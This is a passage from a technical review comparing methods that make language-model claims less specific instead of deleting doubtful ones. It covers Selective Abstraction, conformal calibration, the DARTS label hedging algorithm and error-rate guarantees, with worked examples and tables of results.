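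### How well people agree

Ellinger and Groh later asked people to judge the kind of generality that Granuscore measures, which Ellinger and colleagues had not done. For each of 200 pairs of answers from language models, two annotators with excellent English independently decided which answer was more specific, ignoring truth and length. They could also mark the answers as equally specific or impossible to compare, or note that one was not really an answer.

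They chose the same option for 68% of the pairs. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Here chance alone would have produced agreement on about 29% of the pairs, so

kappa = (0.68 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29) ≈ 0.55

By the usual convention, this is moderate agreement. The two annotators disagreed on nearly a third of the pairs, even though the question looks simple. We should expect some disagreement, because not all answers can be ranked on a single scale of specificity. Even after discussing their differences, the annotators judged 21 of the 200 pairs impossible to compare.

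They agreed on final labels for the 162 pairs that could be ordered or counted as equal, and Ellinger and Groh used these labels to test the automatic measures. A program that called every pair equal would have been right 49% of the time.

| Measure | Agreement with final labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Granuscore | 58% | 0.26 |
| Word count | 64% | 0.38 |
| Granuscore and word count | 70% | 0.48 |
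| GPT-6 Luna, with the annotators' instructions | 75% | 0.57 |

Word count did better than Granuscore here, although it was useless for ordering the short GRANOLA answers. The texts here were whole sentences, and a longer sentence often contains more detail. Adding "and set a new record" to "The skateboarder won the competition" tells the reader more without making any term more specific, so Granuscore isn't designed to detect it. Ellinger and Groh can't tell how far the annotators distinguished added information from more specific terms.

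Granuscore is therefore a doubtful measure to use alone on full sentences. The language model did best but still disagreed with the final labels on a quarter of the pairs. All of these tests cover only which answer is more specific, and people might agree even less about how much more specific it is.

### What the asker wants to know

A claim that Bils "was born on a Tuesday" would, if true, rule out six sevenths of all dates. Ellinger and Groh's formula would give it 0.15, almost as much as "in the twentieth century", and it would score about 0.12 on Goren and colleagues' measure. But it wouldn't help a reader who wants to know how old Bils is or who he is.

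The same claim can be useful to one person and useless to another. A colleague who wants to send Bils a birthday card needs the day and month but not the year. A pension office checking whether he has reached retirement age may need only the year. The formula gives the day and month without the year a value of 0.46 and the year alone a value of 0.54, regardless of who is asking.

A more precise answer also isn't always more useful. In many countries, a writer's work stays in copyright until 70 years after the writer's death. A publisher who wants to reprint a novel in December 2026 can conclude from "she died in the 1940s" that the copyright has run out. The publisher can't tell from "she died in the 1950s", although both claims score 0.36. "She died in 1957" is enough to know that the novel is still in copyright. The exact date would raise the score from 0.54 to 1 but wouldn't help the publisher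 any further.

The scores also fall smoothly towards zero, with no cut-off below which an answer is too vague to be worth giving. Participants in Ackerman and Goldsmith's experiments did apply such a cut-off, and it varied with the question.

The researchers know about this gap. Ellinger and Groh write that a uniform starting range and a fixed penalty don't account for how the value of information varies with context. Goren and colleagues don't offer their measure as a universal definition and think medical and legal uses need their own definitions. Cohen and colleagues assume that the most informative correct answer is the best one, but concede that other users may want something else. Yaniv and Foster argued in 1997 that judging an estimate should involve the people who receive it and use it to make decisions.

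One way to measure how much a coarser claim still tells the reader would be to list the decisions people make with a fact and count how many each version of the claim settles. For a writer's date of death, the list might include whether her work is out of copyright, whether she could have met a certain person, and which anniversary to mark next year. "She died on a Tuesday" would score zero because it settles none of these. This method would take more work than a formula, and the result would depend on who wrote the list.

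## Does coarsening beat deletion in long answers?

A chatbot's biography of a film director may contain 50 claims, some of them invented. Deleting the doubtful ones or making them less specific (coarsening) would make the biography more reliable. Two groups of researchers have compared these methods on the same answers, scoring both the errors and the information that remains. Both found that coarsening does better, but one found a much smaller advantage.

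### Editing a biography claim by claim

Goren and colleagues call their method Selective Abstraction. In one of their examples, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, writes that the director George Cukor was born on August 4, 1899, in St. Paul, Minnesota, to Polish immigrants. Cukor was actually born in New York on July 7, 1899, to a Hungarian Jewish family, so only the year is right. The method has six steps:

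1. The model writes the whole answer.
2. It splits the answer into atomic claims. This sentence yields one about the date, one about the place and one about the parents.
3. It goes through the list of claims, writes a short piece of reasoning about each, and gives each a confidence from 0 to 100.
4. For every claim below the threshold, it writes a specificity ladder. Each step generalizes the detail it is least sure of, by as little as possible, and has to follow from the step before. The model then scores every version.
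5. The most specific version above the threshold replaces the original. If no version is above it, the claim disappears.
6. The model turns the remaining claims into a text. Its instructions are to add nothing and to leave out vague or repeated statements.

The prompt for scoring a ladder includes the original claim's score and an instruction that a more general version should score at least as high. This is meant to stop the model from rating a detailed claim above a more general version of it.

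The paper doesn't give the scores for Cukor's birth date, but these invented ones would produce the published result:

| Version | Confidence |
|---|---|
| born on August 4, 1899 | 55 |
| born in August 1899 | 60 |
| born in 1899 | 70 |
| born in the 1890s | 99 |

With a threshold of 75, the edited biography says Cukor was born in the 1890s in St. Paul to Polish parents. The date is now true, although the method also removed the correct year. The birthplace and the parents' origin are still wrong because the model was more than 75% confident in both. A threshold of 98 removes those two claims and keeps the decade.

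Some errors remain at almost any threshold. Another model, Qwen3-4B, wrote in a biography of the American football player Darrius Heyward-Bey that he attended a high school in Oakland. At a threshold of 99, coarsening changed this to a high school "in California", which is still false because he went to school in Maryland. The same text lists him as the 14th pick in the 2009 draft, although he was the seventh. Deletion with the same scores would have kept that error too.

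Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps from 150 ladders by hand and found that 96% were less specific than the step before and followed from it. The 22 faulty steps could still affect up to 15% of the ladders, because one bad step breaks the guarantee that the coarser claim is at least as likely to be true.

### One number for every threshold

Because risk and coverage both depend on the threshold, Goren and colleagues try every threshold and plot the risk of the edited answers against their coverage. They then measure the area under this risk–coverage curve:

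AURC = ∫ R(φ) dφ

Here φ is coverage and R(φ) is the risk at that coverage. A smaller area is better. If risk rose in a straight line from zero at no coverage to 40% at full coverage, the area would be 0.20, which is also the average risk along the curve.

The area is computed only over the range of coverage that both methods in a comparison reach, so a method's area can change depending on which method it is compared with. For GPT-5.2's biographies, coarsening has an area of 0.075 when compared with deletion and 0.035 when compared with another method that covers a different range.

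To find the errors, a separate AI agent searches Wikipedia for each claim and marks it as unsupported if Wikipedia contradicts it or the agent can't find it. In a hand check of 500 claims, 92% of the claims the agent accepted were right, and it accepted 90% of the right claims. This method probably favors coarsening slightly, because replacing a true birthday with just the year counts as correcting an error if Wikipedia gives only the year.

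Coverage also includes the information in false claims. More than two thirds of the claims in the original Cukor biography were unsupported, so removing only those would reduce coverage a lot without losing any true information.

### The comparison with deletion

Five models answered 183 requests for biographies from the FactScore benchmark, with an average of about 50 atomic claims per answer. They also answered 76 questions on 38 subjects from the LongFact benchmark, with an average of about 61. The deletion method used the same claims and scores but removed every claim that scored below the threshold. In a third method, claim-by-claim self-revision, the model saw one claim at a time with its score and could weaken or remove it without first writing a ladder.

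The table shows how much smaller the area was with Selective Abstraction than with each of the other two methods.

| Model | Deletion, biographies | Deletion, LongFact | Self-revision, biographies | Self-revision, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 10.7% | 17.3% | 13.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.3% | 20.4% | −0.4% | 7.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.8% | 14.0% | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.2% | 11.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
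| Qwen3-4B | 10.5% | 9.9% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| Average | 20.7% | 13.2% | 7.1% | 8.3% |

Selective Abstraction beat deletion in all ten comparisons. The area fell by 35% for GPT-5.2, from 0.116 to 0.075, and by 26% for gpt-oss-120b, from 0.604 to 0.446. GPT-5.2's percentage drop was larger partly because it made so few errors, and its absolute drop was much smaller.

The gains over self-revision were smaller, and the two methods tied on gpt-oss-120b's biographies. Self-revision can also make claims coarser, so much of the advantage over deletion may come from being able to do so, and the ladder may add a little more.

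Goren and colleagues estimated the margins of error by resampling individual claims, but errors in the same answer are often related, so the true margins are probably wider. The 11.3% gain over self-revision for gpt-oss-20b's biographies also looks wrong, because it lies outside its own 95% interval of 16.4% to 23.0%.

Other methods produce one edited answer instead of a range of them, so Goren and colleagues compared each method's risk with Selective Abstraction's at the same coverage. DRAG, which combines several sampled answers, had a risk 16 percentage points higher on biographies and 26 points higher on LongFact. Asking the model to match its level of detail to its uncertainty as it wrote resulted in a risk 12 and 10 points higher, respectively.

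In the closest of these methods, which was also one of the simplest, the model reread its whole answer once and removed or weakened whatever it doubted. On LongFact, this was only 4.5 points worse on average. It was about as good for GPT-5.2 and 1.9 points better for gpt-oss-20b. Its weakness is that users can't adjust it. When Goren and colleagues told two models to keep only what they were at least 10%, 50% or 90% sure of, the results were much the same.

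### Confidence scores, rewriting and cost

The method needs scores that rank right claims above wrong ones. Goren and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-120b's biographies by measuring how often a randomly chosen right claim scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The model's stated confidence gave 74%, and the best score calculated from its word probabilities gave 69%. A third score, based on the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether a claim was true or false, gave only 35%, so it tended to rank wrong claims above right ones.

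Coarsening still beat deletion with a weaker confidence score. When both methods used word probabilities, coarsening's area was 27% smaller than deletion's, almost the same reduction as with stated confidence. Its area of 0.52 was even smaller than the 0.60 for deletion with stated confidence, though the ranges of coverage may differ slightly. A likely reason is that coarsening loses less information when a score is wrongly low. If a true birthday gets a low score, deletion removes the whole claim, while coarsening may keep the year.

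Rewriting the selected claims as a text could lose or change some of them. In 500 rewritten answers, AI judges found that 95.6% of the claims were intact, 2.0% had lost some detail, 2.1% had disappeared and 0.2% had changed meaning. With about 49 claims per answer, roughly two claims in each answer lost detail or disappeared, and one claim in every 11 answers changed meaning.

Editing claims separately can also remove context that another claim needs, as happened when deletion removed a warning that "John Estes" was ambiguous. Goren and colleagues checked ten biographies by gpt-oss-120b and found 114 cases where one claim depended on another for its meaning. Editing made only four of the dependent claims unclear.

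The extra steps take time. As an alternative, Goren and colleagues tried, on ten biographies, letting the model reason for longer before it answered.

| Model and method | Seconds per answer | Risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, short reasoning | 109 | 80.9% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, long reasoning | 231 | 79.3% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, short reasoning, coarsened at 50 | 281 | 70.9% | 84% |
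| gpt-oss-20b, short reasoning | 9 | 91.8% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b, long reasoning | 89 | 80.1% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b, short reasoning, coarsened at 20 | 80 | 80.0% | 63% |

For the larger model, coarsening reduced risk far more than extra reasoning did. For the smaller one, extra reasoning reached the same risk as light coarsening in about the same time, but light coarsening lost over a third of the information. Higher thresholds reduced the smaller model's risk further, to 64% at a threshold of 80, but coverage fell to 36%. Ellinger and Groh train models to write at a suitable level of detail from the start, so their answers don't need a separate editing step.

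### Are the edited answers more useful?

Goren and colleagues also used three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol to judge which answer would be more useful to the person who had asked the question. The runs compared 100 pairs of original and coarsened answers, without labels showing which was which, and could look up facts on the web. The majority chose the coarsened answer in 58 pairs, the original in 21, and a tie in the other 21.

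The results depended heavily on which model wrote the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the coarsened answer won 18 times out of 20 and never lost. For GPT-5.2, it won 3 times and lost 12. In many of those losses, the two answers seemed about equally accurate, and the original had more detail or was better organized.

GPT-5.2 was also the model with the largest percentage gain over deletion on biographies, so a large gain on the curve doesn't mean readers are better off with the edited answer. When an answer contains few errors, editing has little to fix, and every unnecessary change loses information. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so this problem may be worse with newer models that make fewer mistakes.

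A person judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the AI majority on 25, which is some evidence that the AI judges are reliable. But the experiment compared coarsened answers only with unedited ones, so it doesn't show whether readers prefer a coarsened biography to a shorter one with the doubtful claims deleted.

### A smaller gain on more accurate drafts

In an April 2026 preprint, Huang and colleagues tested a simpler method on answers that were already mostly right. GPT-5.4 answered all 2,280 LongFact questions, and their program extracted 11,705 claims, about five per answer. A language model wrote one coarser version of each claim, and a scoring program then estimated how well the available evidence supported each version.

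The method keeps the original claim if its score reaches one threshold. If it doesn't, the method uses the coarser version, provided that version's score reaches a second threshold, and otherwise omits the claim. Huang and colleagues set the thresholds in two ways. One fixed them in advance, at 0.78 for originals and 0.58 for coarser versions. The other, calibration, tried many pairs on questions set aside for this and chose the pair with the highest utility.

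Utility is the average score per claim under the paper's weights, which give 0.6 points for a supported coarse version and subtract one point for an unsupported claim. The calibration also required 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of the stated claims were unsupported. That limit can't have mattered much, because only 7.7% were unsupported before any editing.

Huang and colleagues don't report how many claims each policy made coarser, but the numbers can be estimated from their figures. With calibration, the edited answers contained 11,085 claims. If each original counts as 1 and each coarse version as 0.6, the total is about 10,980. Each coarse claim lowers the total by 0.4, so the difference of about 105 implies about 261 coarse claims. The same calculation gives the other approximate counts in the table.

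| Policy | Originals kept | Coarse claims | Unsupported claims left | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 0 | 901 | 0.846 |
| Keep or drop whole answers | 7,365 | 0 | 129 | 0.607 |
| Deletion | 10,823 | 0 | 133 | 0.902 |
| Coarsening, fixed thresholds | 8,840 | 2,108 | 72 | 0.852 |
| Coarsening, calibrated | 10,824 | 261 | 150 | 0.913 |
| Coarsening with perfect knowledge of what is supported | 10,803 | 253 | 0 | 0.936 |

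Calibrated coarsening and deletion kept almost the same number of original claims. If they kept the same claims, the only difference was that coarsening added 261 vaguer ones, of which about 244 were supported and 17 were not. Deletion alone achieved five sixths of coarsening's improvement in utility over the unedited answers.

Whether that last sixth is worth having depends on the penalty for an error. With a one-point penalty, the 244 supported claims easily outweigh the 17 unsupported ones. Deletion would score higher if the penalty were more than about nine points.

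With the fixed thresholds, coarsening did worse than deletion and barely better than no editing. It weakened about 2,000 claims that deletion kept unchanged, and most of those must have been supported, since only 133 of the claims deletion kept were unsupported. But coarsening left the fewest errors of any policy usable in practice, so it would beat deletion if the penalty for an error were more than about 11 points.

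Fixed thresholds can be unreliable because the same score may mean quite different things when it comes from different scoring programs. In one of the smaller trials, on 140 LongFact questions with a scoring program fitted to only 30 examples, the same thresholds of 0.78 and 0.58 made about 686 of the 721 stated claims coarse. Utility was 0.584, compared with 0.929 after calibration.

Coarsening had little room to improve on deletion, as the last row of the table shows. Only 253 of the 901 unsupported original claims had a coarser version that was supported. Someone who knew which claims were supported would score 0.923 by deleting the rest and 0.936 by coarsening them where possible, a difference of 0.013.

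Several differences could explain why Goren and colleagues found a larger advantage than Huang and colleagues. Most of the models they tested made far more errors, and they used about four coarser or equally specific versions of each claim, while Huang and colleagues allowed only one. Goren and colleagues also averaged their results over all thresholds, including high ones where deletion removes most of the answer. Huang and colleagues measured each policy at a single setting, which is closer to how someone would use it.

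### Fewer errors or just more easy truths?

Adding true claims to an answer lowers its risk even if all its errors remain. *Core* points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score if it only repeated "Biden is a human" ten times. Models trained to write obvious or repetitive text scored over 80% without showing any substantial knowledge.

This also happens with ordinary answers. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used a filter to find claims that were true but irrelevant to the request. When they stopped giving credit for these claims, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 7 percentage points in biographies and by 11 to 15 points in answers to more general requests. These figures are upper limits, because in a hand check only 55% of the removed claims were irrelevant.

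Coarse claims are usually on topic, but they can have the same effect. Suppose an answer has ten claims, five of them wrong. The model assigns low confidence to four claims, three of them wrong, and high confidence to the other six, two of them wrong.

| Method | Claims stated | Wrong claims | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Deleting the four doubtful claims | 6 | 2 | 33% |
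| Replacing them with vague true ones | 10 | 2 | 20% |

Deletion and coarsening leave the same two errors, but coarsening has the lower risk because it states more claims.

Comparing methods at equal coverage solves only part of this problem. It prevents one method from appearing safer just because it removes more information than the other. But because coverage measures information while risk counts claims, adding claims that contain little information can lower risk without changing coverage much. If the four vague claims in the example contain almost no information, both edited answers have nearly the same coverage, and coarsening still appears to be much safer.

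Dilution could have a large effect. By Goren and colleagues' measure, "born in England" keeps about 70% of the information in "born in London". If every claim in a coarsened answer kept 70%, the answer would need 1.43 times as many claims as one edited by deletion to reach the same coverage. With the same number of errors, its risk would be 30% lower. This reduction is larger than the average gains over deletion, 20.7% and 13.2%, so dilution could in principle explain much of them.

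It can't explain all of the method's effects. The published percentages for Cukor's biography fit 30 unsupported claims out of 43 before editing and 13 out of 34 at a threshold of 75. For Heyward-Bey, they fit 27 out of 46 before editing and 3 out of 17 at a threshold of 99. The number of errors fell sharply in both cases, along with the number of claims. But these examples compare coarsening with no editing, and deletion would have removed many of the same errors.

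Coarsening should also bring a real reduction in errors at equal coverage. It loses less information per doubtful claim than deletion does, so it can use a higher threshold for the same coverage and deal with more of the errors. The instruction to leave out vague statements should limit dilution as well, but it doesn't always work. At a threshold of 98, Cukor's biography ends by saying that at the end of his life he "was an older adult".

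A better test would be to count the wrong claims each method leaves at the same coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar measure, generalized risk, for programs that can decline to classify difficult cases. Generalized risk is the number of errors divided by the number of all cases, including those the program declined. In the ten-claim example, deletion and coarsening would both score 20%.

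Traub and colleagues also criticize the usual area under the curve because it gives too much weight to confident errors. These errors remain at every threshold, and at low coverage few other claims are left. When they used generalized risk instead, their ranking of the confidence scores changed substantially on five of six datasets.

The ordinary measure is still useful for judging how likely a particular sentence is to be wrong, but generalized risk is better for judging how many false claims an editing method leaves in. Neither measure accounts for which claims matter most. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had a model remove the most important information from answers to open-ended questions. The average share of supported claims stayed at 83.6%. When the model falsified that information instead, the share fell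 only to 78.8%.

In Huang and colleagues' results, coarsening did better than deletion because it kept more information, not because extra true claims diluted the errors. Their utility subtracts a full point for each unsupported claim, however many true ones surround it. About 6% of the coarse claims added by calibration were wrong, compared with 1.2% of the claims that deletion kept. As a share of all 11,705 original claims, deletion left 1.1% as errors and calibrated coarsening left 1.3%.

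## Can coarsening meet a promised error rate?

Someone who uses a language model may want a guarantee in advance that, for example, no more than 10% of its answers will be wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto's method provides such a guarantee by deleting claims. Coarsening makes this harder because the guarantee must also cover the new statements it produces.

### Choosing a label for a picture

Image recognition researchers worked on a simpler version of this problem first. In 2012 the best program for sorting pictures into about 10,000 categories was right only 16.7% of the time. Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Your Bets*, pointed out that a program could always be right by labelling every picture "entity", the broadest category. They looked for the most informative labels that would still be right, say, 90% of the time.

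They used an existing hierarchy of categories, in which a kangaroo is also a mammal, an animal and an entity. Any of these labels counts as correct for a picture of a kangaroo. A correct label earns a reward, r, equal to the number of times it halves the list of possible categories, so "entity" earns nothing. Their algorithm, DARTS, has three steps:

1. An ordinary classifier gives each specific category a probability. The probability of a broader label is the sum of the probabilities of the categories under it.
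2. For each picture, the program picks the label with the highest value of (r + λ) × p, where p is the label's probability and λ is a number that is the same for every picture.
3. The program checks the accuracy of its labels on pictures whose categories are known. It raises λ if the accuracy is too low, lowers it if the accuracy is higher than necessary, and repeats this until the accuracy just meets the target.

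The multiplier λ works as a penalty for errors. If a wrong label loses λ points, a label's expected score is rp − λ(1 − p), which equals (r + λ)p − λ. The last term is the same for every label, so the label with the highest expected score is also the one with the highest (r + λ)p. Most of the scoring rules in earlier sections require someone to decide how bad an error is, but here one only has to choose a target, and the search finds the penalty that meets it.

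The rule also works for dates. The speaker from earlier sections knows that Mark Bils was born in the twentieth century and gives "in 1958" a probability of 0.80 and "in the 1950s" 0.96. The year is worth 6.6 halvings and the decade 3.3. She should give the year if λ is below about 13, the decade if it is between 13 and 80, and only the century above that. So even with a target of 90%, she might give a year she is only 80% sure of if her other answers are safe enough to make up for it, which she could not do under a confidence bar of 0.9.

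With 1,000 categories and 90% accuracy, DARTS gave 28% of the pictures a specific label, 55% an intermediate one such as "dog", and 17% the label "entity". With more than 7,000 categories, the shares were 19%, 64% and 17%. Deng and colleagues could set any accuracy target, because the label "entity" is always correct.

In *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024) start from the most likely specific category and climb the hierarchy until the label's probability reaches a threshold. If a label is correct, every label above it is too. Each picture therefore has a lowest safe threshold, and Mohri and Hashimoto's way of choosing a threshold from a ranked list works here too. Across 1,115 image models, this method missed a 95% target by 0.02 percentage points on average, compared with 0.69 for DARTS.

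A single label can be much too broad when the likely categories are in different branches. If someone was born around New Year 1960, for example, no single decade covers the likely dates, and "the twentieth century" is too broad. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore also allows answers that combine a few labels, which leaves fewer possible categories but takes more computation.

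### From 100 answers to one vaguer claim

Most questions don't come with a hierarchy of answers, so Jiang and colleagues build one for each question from a model's own guesses. Their method, Conformal Linguistic Calibration, treats a claim as the set of possible worlds in which it is true.

Nobody can list possible worlds, so the method works with sets of answers instead:

1. A small model, Llama 3 8B, answers the question 100 times.
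2. A larger model, GPT-4o, picks out the distinct answers, treating "New York" and "NYC" as the same. A program counts how often each one occurs.
3. The commonest answer forms the first set. GPT-4o then adds the answers most similar to those already in the set, making larger and larger sets until they include all 100 samples.
4. For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim that fits the answers inside it but not those outside.
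5. A statistical test determines how many of the 100 samples a set has to cover. The method then gives the claim for the smallest set that covers that many.

In the paper's example, the question is which US city is the largest, and the model's answers include Los Angeles, New York and Chicago. A set containing Los Angeles and New York gives the claim "a coastal city", which is true of both but not of Chicago.

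Adding the most frequent answers first would often produce sets that are hard to describe. Suppose the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, and the others are 2016 and 2019. The method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more frequent, because 2019 and 2020 are easier to cover with one phrase.

In the fourth step, GPT-4o has to describe the small model's guesses, even those that contradict its own knowledge. When Jiang and colleagues presented the guesses as facts, GPT-4o often left out the false ones. They therefore asked it to summarize the belief of an imaginary person who thinks the answer is one of those in the set and none of the others.

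One of the questions was where Pepi Litman was born. The most common answer, Kyiv, was wrong. A claim covering a larger set of answers, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong. The grader accepted a claim covering a still larger set, "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine". The asker learns the country from this last claim, which is more than they would learn from "I don't know".

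The example also shows a weakness of describing guesses. The model's guesses were presumably well-known cities, so the resulting claim was that Litman was born in a major center. That claim would have been false if she had been born in a Ukrainian village, although "in Ukraine" would still have been true. A ladder that starts from "Kyiv" and drops one detail at a time would probably have reached "in Ukraine".

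One author checked by hand how well 53 of the claims described their sets, noting which answers each claim fitted. Of the answers that fitted a claim, 81% belonged to its set (the precision). Of the answers in the sets, 91% fitted the claim (the recall). A claim that fits extra answers is only vaguer than it needs to be, but a claim that leaves out an answer from its set is false if that answer is the right one.

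### Choosing how vague to be

GPT-4o writes each claim separately, so the claim for a larger set can be false even when the claim for a smaller set is true. For example, it might describe a small set as "a town in Poland" and a larger one as "a European capital" when the right answer is a small Polish town. If each claim followed from the claim for the next smaller set, a true claim could never become false as the sets grew. Every question would then have a smallest safe set, and one could rank these sets the way Mohri and Hashimoto rank thresholds.

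Jiang and colleagues therefore use a test that doesn't require errors to fall steadily. The test comes from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) and was designed for any system with an adjustable setting, which here is the number of samples that a set has to cover. The user chooses a limit on the error rate, such as 40%, and an acceptable chance that the real error rate will exceed it, such as 10%. The test checks each setting on questions with known answers. It accepts a setting only if one with a real error rate above the limit would be very unlikely to make so few errors.

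Here is an invented example with 200 questions and a limit of 40%.

| Samples the set must cover | Wrong claims out of 200 | Chance of so few errors if the real rate were 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.2% |
| 80 | 56 | less than 0.1% |
| 60 | 66 | 2.5% |
| 40 | 76 | 31% |
| 20 | 98 | more than 99% |

Covering 40 samples led to errors on 38% of the questions, which is below the limit but could easily be luck. Covering 60 looks much safer. However, testing five settings gives five chances to be fooled by luck. A simple remedy is to divide the 10% among the settings and require less than 2% for each, which only 80 and 100 would meet.

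Testing the settings in an order fixed beforehand is often better. The procedure starts with the setting that seems safest, allows the full 10% for each test, and stops at the first failure. In the example, it would accept 100, 80 and 60, then stop when 40 fails. The user can then choose any accepted setting, normally 60 because it gives the most specific claims.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with at least 90% probability, every setting accepted in this way has a real error rate within the limit. The percentages in the table come from the binomial distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a more cautious formula, partly because it also has to work for partial errors. The proof holds however good or bad the model is, but it requires the calibration questions to be a random sample of the questions the system will face. If the model is too poor to meet the limit at any setting,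 the test will usually accept none.

### Results on short questions

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on SimpleQA and 4,289 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, using half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing. On SimpleQA, they tried many limits on the error rate, from 95% down to 55%. On both datasets, the error rates on the test questions stayed within the limits and were usually close to them, so the method didn't make claims much vaguer than necessary to meet the limits.

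The promises were weak, though, since even a 55% limit allows more than half of the answers to be wrong. At the vaguest settings, around half of the claims were still wrong on SimpleQA, and roughly 30% on Natural Questions. A set that covers all 100 samples can still lead to a wrong claim if the right answer isn't among them and the claim doesn't happen to fit it. DARTS could always fall back on "entity", but this method has no claim that is certain to be true. Adding "I don't know" as a last step would let it meet stricter limits, but only by refusing many questions.

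At the vaguer settings, the small model was right more often than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2% on SimpleQA. The comparison favours the small model because the test's ordinary grading, used for GPT-4o, gives no credit for a true but less specific answer.

Jiang and colleagues also compared their method with refusing to answer. The refusing model's confidence was the share of the same 100 samples that gave the most common answer. On SimpleQA, the vaguer claims were right much more often than the answers the refusing model still gave. On Natural Questions, the vaguer claims became steadily more accurate as the sets grew, while the refusing model's accuracy was unstable when it refused many questions.

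These results support coarsening, but it is hard to say how strongly. The paper matches refusing 60% of the questions with giving claims that cover 60% of the samples on average, and these may not lose the same amount of information. Its measure of information, which comes from *Core*, fell steadily as the sets grew, but the paper doesn't use that measure to match the two methods.

The method also takes a lot of computation, since every question requires 100 answers and several calls to a larger model. The guarantee still holds with fewer samples, but there are fewer levels to choose from. On average, 20 samples gave about 9 distinct answers per question, compared with 24 for 100 samples.

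### Training a model to do the rewriting

To avoid this, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to rewrite a claim in one step, using 3,770 examples from the two sets of questions. Each example contained a claim, a phrase such as "are somewhat confident", and a rewrite of the claim to suit that level of confidence. Two of the three trained versions of the model also learned from pairs of rewrites, one with the right level of detail and one with clearly the wrong level.

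They tested the rewriters on atomic claims from biographies, although the training examples included none. All three made the claims more accurate as the requested confidence rose from "guess" to "certain". The same model without this training also made claims vaguer when asked, but the result didn't consistently match the requested confidence.

The trained rewriter treats easy and hard claims differently. It left the claim that the United States was founded on July 4, 1776 unchanged even when asked for a confident claim. It kept Miguel Díaz's full birth date, May 8, 1994, when asked for a guess, but gave only the year when asked to be somewhat confident. It changed "Kadegaon is located in the Kolhapur district" to a claim that names only the Indian state of Maharashtra. Some of its other rewrites contain almost no information.

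The rewriter lacks the original method's guarantee. Jiang and colleagues used the calibration results to match each phrase to a level of vagueness, but those results came from short questions, and the rewriter has no samples to check when it edits a biography. Even when it was asked for claims it was certain of, Wikipedia supported only around 80% of them.

### One threshold for every claim in a long answer

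Goren and colleagues also describe how to choose the threshold for Selective Abstraction, their method of editing long answers. The user sets a target error rate and supplies a calibration set of prompts. The model answers the prompts and writes a ladder for every claim, and a grader checks each version.

Each claim has a critical threshold, which is the lowest threshold at which the method would pick a true version. It is zero if the original claim is true. For George Cukor's birth date, the invented scores in the previous section were 55 for "August 4, 1899", 60 for "August 1899" and 70 for "1899". The critical threshold is 60 because the method stops choosing the false month there and gives the true year.

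The procedure ranks the critical thresholds of all the claims and picks one using the formula that Mohri and Hashimoto use for whole answers. Suppose nine claims have critical thresholds of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 40, 60, 75 and 95, and the permitted error rate is 20%. The procedure picks the eighth, so the threshold is 75.

The formula works for ladders because raising the threshold can only make the chosen version less specific, and a true claim stays true if each version follows from the one before. About 4% of the steps in the ladders were faulty, so a true claim can occasionally become false.

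Goren and colleagues drew a new calibration set 100 times for each of five models on each of two benchmarks, using 30% of the prompts each time. The average error rate was close to the target throughout, although individual runs varied. The procedure is designed to match the target rather than stay below it, so the real error rate is about as likely to be slightly above the target as below it, depending on which prompts are in the calibration set. *Learn then Test* would keep the error rate at or below the target at least 90% of the time. Someone using the ranking method could get similar protection by setting a target lower than the rate they need.

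How much lower depends on the size of the calibration set. For the biographies, this set is 30% of the prompts, or about 55 answers containing 2,750 claims. If the claims were independent and the target was 20%, the real error rate would be within about 1.3 percentage points of the target for 90% of calibration sets. But claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, since a model that confuses two people will get many details wrong. If the claims in each answer were either all right or all wrong, the margin would be about 9 points. Goren and colleagues prove their guarantee for exchangeable claims, meaning claims whose order carries no information. Claims that come in groups from the same answers don't fully meet that condition.

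The promised error rate also differs from the one a reader would expect, because the formula appears to count a claim as a success when no version of it passes the threshold and the method omits it. If the target is 20% and the method omits half of the claims, up to 40% of the remaining claims could be wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) makes a similar objection to an earlier method for refusing questions. That method limits how often a model both answers and is wrong, but a user who has received an answer wants to know how likely that answer is to be wrong.

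### What the promise covers

The error rate in these guarantees is an average. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as the loss averaged over all the cases a system might face. Suppose half of the claims are about professions and 98% of them are right, while the other half are about dates and 82% are right. The system meets the promised 90% accuracy, but a reader who looks up a date has an 18% chance of getting a false one. Calibrating dates separately would help, but the guarantee would still be only an average over dates.

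The guarantee also applies only to questions like those in the calibration set. A threshold chosen for questions about film directors may not suit questions about minor chemists, whom the model knows less about. Goren and colleagues tested this by choosing thresholds on LongFact and using them on biographies. The error rates were further from the targets than on LongFact but still broadly followed them, especially when the target was low. This is encouraging for anyone who has to reuse a threshold, but there is no mathematical guarantee that it will work on other kinds of questions.

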